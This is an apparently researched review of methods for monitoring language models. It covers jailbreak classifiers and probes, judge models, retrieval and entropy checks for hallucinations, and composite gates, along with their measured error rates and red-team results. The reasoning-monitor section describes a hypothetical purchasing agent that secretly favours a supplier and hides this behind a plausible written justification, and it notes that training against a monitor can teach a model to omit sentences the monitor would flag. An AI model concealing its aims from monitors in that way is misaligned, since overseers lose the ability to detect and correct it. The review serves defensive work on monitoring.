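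Testers who tried to defeat this design found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older design that assessed prompts and answers separately. The new rate is about half the old one, but so few weaknesses were found that the difference could be due to chance. If both designs were equally robust, a gap at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time.

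A two-stage version saves computation by running one classifier on every exchange and a better one, which needs about three times as much computation, only on the roughly 10% that look suspicious. This takes about 43% as much computation as running the better classifier on everything (1/3 + 1/10). The final version uses a probe as the first stage and a probe combined with a classifier as the second. It needed about 40 times less computation than the single classifier that read every exchange, and it flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model does.

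The low flag rate matters because harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example with 100 harmful outputs in a million, a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate stopped about 50,000 outputs to catch 90 harmful ones. A classifier that flags 0.05% of outputs would stop 500. If it also caught 90 harmful ones, about 18% of the stopped outputs would be harmful, compared with 0.2% for the gate. The 90 is an assumption, because the testers measured how hard the system is to defeat, not what share of harmful requests it catches. The entropy-based jailbreak detector SENTRY, by contrast, flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design.

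### Judges and probes on the same prompts

A judge model needs only written instructions, not training for the task, but each assessment takes another model call. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with probes at recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitors in the study read prompts, not outputs. The overall error in the table is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

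| Monitor | Overall error | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7% | 11% | 55% | 42% |
| Probe: highest-scoring window | 2.6% | 9% | 3% | 42% |
| Probe: average over all tokens | 6.2% | 14% | 99% | 48% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the request. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 90-token request contributes one ten-thousandth of the average. The better probe scores every window of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It was trained only on short prompts, so its advantage on long ones comes from its design.

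In the main results of the paper by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower error than the probe they selected, although one caption claims that the probes outperform language models. The probe's advantage is cost, which they estimate at less than one ten-thousandth of Flash's. Letting the probe decide clear cases and sending the other 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

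A judge can also assess whether an answer is true, but it can hallucinate too, as Cherif notes, and it may share the model's misconceptions.

### Checks against retrieved sources

A retrieval check splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a model to check whether the evidence supports it. Because it uses outside evidence, it can catch an error that appears in every sample from the generating model.

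In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark names, dates, citations and other specific details as supported or unsupported. They tested this check by inserting 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

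At those rates, in a text with 36 right details and 4 wrong ones, the check would flag about 3 of the wrong details and 6 of the right ones. False alarms could be more common for obscure subjects, because true details that few websites mention are hard to support. Retrieval checks are also too slow to run as the model writes. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

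### Probes against semantic entropy in long texts

Obeso and colleagues used the web-search check to label training data for a faster monitor. Their probes read the model's activations at each token and estimate whether that token belongs to an invented detail. One version is a linear probe. The other adds a trained adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model, which improves detection but can change how the model writes.

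The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. LongFact requires long factual answers, and HealthBench requires long medical ones. TriviaQA has short answers, and MATH tests mathematical reasoning.

| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
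| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Both probes far outperform the entropy measures on long texts. At a 10% false-alarm rate on LongFact, the adapter probe found 72% of the invented details, while semantic entropy found 39%. The probes' advantage is less consistent on shorter tasks. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 to 0.92), and semantic entropy did about as well as the probe on MATH.

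The long-text comparison probably overstates the probes' advantage, because the same web-search check labelled both their training data and the test data. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84%. A probe can learn to reproduce the check's mistakes and score higher as a result, while semantic entropy can't. Still, this is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 0.15 in AUROC.

The probes can also miss errors that involve only real names. If a text credits one scientist with another's discovery, there may be no invented detail to find. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production, since meaningfully reducing false answers currently means losing about half of the correct ones.

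In broader tests, methods that read activations do not always outperform those that use output probabilities. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues found that SAPLMA, a classifier trained on activations, had an AUROC of 0.93 on tool calls by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.60 for semantic entropy. SAPLMA reached only 0.67 on summaries, and it had trained on examples from the same datasets. For a smaller Llama model, methods that read activations averaged 0.659, slightly below the 0.665 for methods that use output probabilities.

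### Reading the written reasoning

A reasoning monitor gives the model's written reasoning to a judge, which looks for mistakes or bad aims. It could expose the purchasing agent that favours one supplier if the reasoning includes a line such as "choose this supplier even though the price is higher".

The monitor fails if the model writes a plausible price comparison and then orders from the same supplier anyway. Developers could make this more likely by rewarding the model for reasoning that the monitor approves, since the model could learn to leave out sentences the monitor would flag. Customers also can't use the method if the company that sells the model hides the model's reasoning.

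### Can text alone reveal a fabrication?

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that a monitor that sees only text cannot reliably separate knowledge from plausible fabrication. It recommends that companies provide token entropy and log-probabilities along with the text.

Their first proof uses the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should report the conclusion in a possible world where the study exists and decline to answer in one where it doesn't. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so it is equally likely to answer in both. If honesty requires the right response at least 90% of the time in each world, the model would have to both answer and decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible.

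The second proof concerns training. A supervisor with a limited budget can't check the claimed conclusion, so it sees the same text in both worlds and gives it the same reward. Training then can't teach the model to give this answer in one world and decline in the other. Mason and Anand add that more judges don't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on.

These conclusions follow from the premises, but the premises are restrictive. The first proof assumes the same model in both worlds. In practice, if the study exists, the training data may include articles about it, and the model will be different. A fixed model also computes the same token entropy for the same question in both worlds, so the argument applies to entropy as much as to text. For this problem, Mason and Anand recommend giving the model outside information, such as retrieved documents. The second proof assumes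 that checking is impractical, which may be true of an obscure finding but not of a citation that can be looked up in a database. It also considers one response in isolation, but rewards on questions that the supervisor can check might teach the model a general habit of declining questions it lacks the information to answer.

Results from Obeso and colleagues also suggest that text carries useful information. They used probes in one model to check text written by another, without access to the writing model's activations. AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text the probed model had written.

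#### The experiment

Mason and Anand tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the other half had none because they concerned invented people, fake citations or future events. The models' self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they should have been less confident. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757.

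Reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36 into one of 0.64 to 0.72. Self-reported confidence is text, so this result conflicts with the claim that text carries no reliable signal, at least on these questions. But an operator couldn't count on the reversal elsewhere, because in the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, self-reported confidence was clearly better than chance without being reversed.

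The method description also suggests that these AUROCs compare answerable with unanswerable questions, rather than correct with incorrect responses. The models responded correctly in 75.8% of cases, or about 606 of 800. At most 400 of those correct responses were to answerable questions, so the models must have responded correctly to at least 206 of the 400 unanswerable ones. If a model is asked about a treaty that never existed and confidently says so, it is correct, but its confidence would still count towards the inversion.

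The experiment also measured accuracy when someone checks a limited share of the responses and replaces any fabrication with a refusal. The table shows the results. The rows for random and perfect selection are calculated from the starting accuracy of 75.8%, assuming that each check fixes any error it finds.

| How responses are selected for checking | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
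| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By token entropy, with citation lookup | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfectly | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

Entropy gives 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points more than length. Checking 10 of every 100 responses finds about 6 errors if they are chosen by entropy, 3 or 4 if chosen by length, and 2 or 3 if chosen at random. This is a real benefit for a score that adds about 2.4% to the cost of running the model.

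However, length is the only text baseline in this comparison. Length can perform nearly as well as semantic entropy on short answers, as discussed earlier, but it is a weaker baseline here because Mason and Anand selected responses so that right and wrong ones had similar lengths within each category. They did not test semantic entropy or a strong judge model. The results therefore support using entropy to decide what to check, but not the claim that entropy can detect errors that text-based monitors cannot.

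#### Where the entropy signal fails

Mason and Anand themselves list several failures, including confident errors and low-entropy refusals, where an honest "I don't know" looks the same as a confident fact. They expect the signal to weaken as models learn to decline more often.

An entropy gate would stop real citations more readily than invented ones, because a model can easily produce something like "Smith et al., 2024" with low entropy, while recalling the details of a real paper involves more uncertainty. Looking citations up in a database avoids this problem, and it raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when 30% of responses were checked.

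The paper is also inconsistent about its main signal, entropy. Fabrications have higher entropy than known facts in one chart, but lower entropy according to another chart's caption.

### Combining monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad outputs, and a gate stops an output if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same outputs, the second monitor adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. With a correlation of ρ between the misses, both miss

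0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

For ρ = 0.5, this is 12%. Using two monitors can also raise the false-alarm rate. If each wrongly stops 5% of good outputs, the pair stops between 5% and 10% of them, so a fair test would compare the pair with a single monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

Two agreement scores usually miss the same important errors. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong answers, 60 vary between samples and 40 are always the same. Two agreement scores each catch 80% of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones, so each misses 52. About 42 errors would pass both scores, because all 40 repeated errors pass, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give only 27. If the operator instead pairs one agreement score with a retrieval check that catches 80% of both kinds, only about 10 errors pass.

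#### A composite gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that combines three signals, each between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three answers, P is the word overlap between answers to the original and a reworded question, and C is the share of words in the answer that also appear in the supplied sources. The gate withholds the answer if

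1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

An earlier version of the work, *Hallucination as Misclassification*, was a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The main test used three older OpenAI models and five groups of ten items: answerable questions, unanswerable ones, conflicting sources, on-topic sources that lacked the answer, and unanswerable questions with pressure to answer confidently. The table shows how often each system answered correctly or declined when it should have. "Instruction" means telling the model to decline if the evidence is insufficient.

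| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |

For the two better models, the instruction alone did as well as the instruction and the gate together, although Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate improved the result by one item out of 50. That gain is too small for a gate that needs about 22 model calls per question, by Hintsanen's estimate.

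The gate failed mainly on conflicting sources, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave an answer that passed in 7 of 10 cases. The models picked one source and repeated its answer, so all three signals were high enough for the answer to pass. Even at the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46, C = 0.26), the score is 0.54 and the answer narrowly passes. The third signal was meant to add outside evidence, but it only counts shared words, so copying from the wrong source also raises it.

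The gate looked more useful in a second test, which asked 100 questions without sources and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-3.5-turbo was instructed to decline but did so on only 62 questions, while the gate withheld all 100 answers. A simple rule against answering without sources would have scored 100% for every model. Without sources, C is zero, so A and P must add up to at least 1.35 for an answer to pass. If the three answers all count as different, A is 1/3 and the gate withholds the answer whatever P is.

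#### More signals and adaptive thresholds

*BEACON* (2026) combines 31 features, including semantic entropy, stability under rewording, and the consistency of the model's reasoning. Its best run had an AUROC of 0.825 on its own benchmark, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. The other features evidently added information on that benchmark. But many of them still measure whether the model agrees with itself, so the result doesn't show that the combination catches errors the model makes consistently.

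Anthropic's combination of a classifier and a probe uses two kinds of evidence that are more distinct from each other, text and activations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the classifier and probe seemed to pick up different signals and were more robust together than either was alone.

*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) combines five detectors, for unsafe content, low confidence, questions beyond the model's knowledge, unsuitable tone, and repetition. Because they look for different problems, they should be less likely to miss the same errors than five uncertainty scores would be. The confidence detector adds up perplexity, entropy and the variance of token probabilities. All three are calculated from token probabilities, so they can all miss the same confident error.

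The system adjusts each threshold to the subject and to the user's past behaviour:

threshold = base + α × sensitivity of the subject − β × trust in the user

The safety detector's threshold comes to 0.95 for medical questions and 0.70 for creative writing. Sharma and colleagues call the medical setting stricter, but their safety score rises with suspicious keywords and patterns. If the system blocks prompts that score above the threshold, 0.95 is the more lenient setting.

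To save time, fast checks run first and pass only unclear cases to slower ones. Sharma and colleagues estimate an average of 4.3 milliseconds per query, but they count only the last stage each query reaches. Including the earlier stages raises the average to about 5.5 milliseconds. Neither estimate includes the time the model takes to generate an answer, which the confidence detector needs before it can compute a score.
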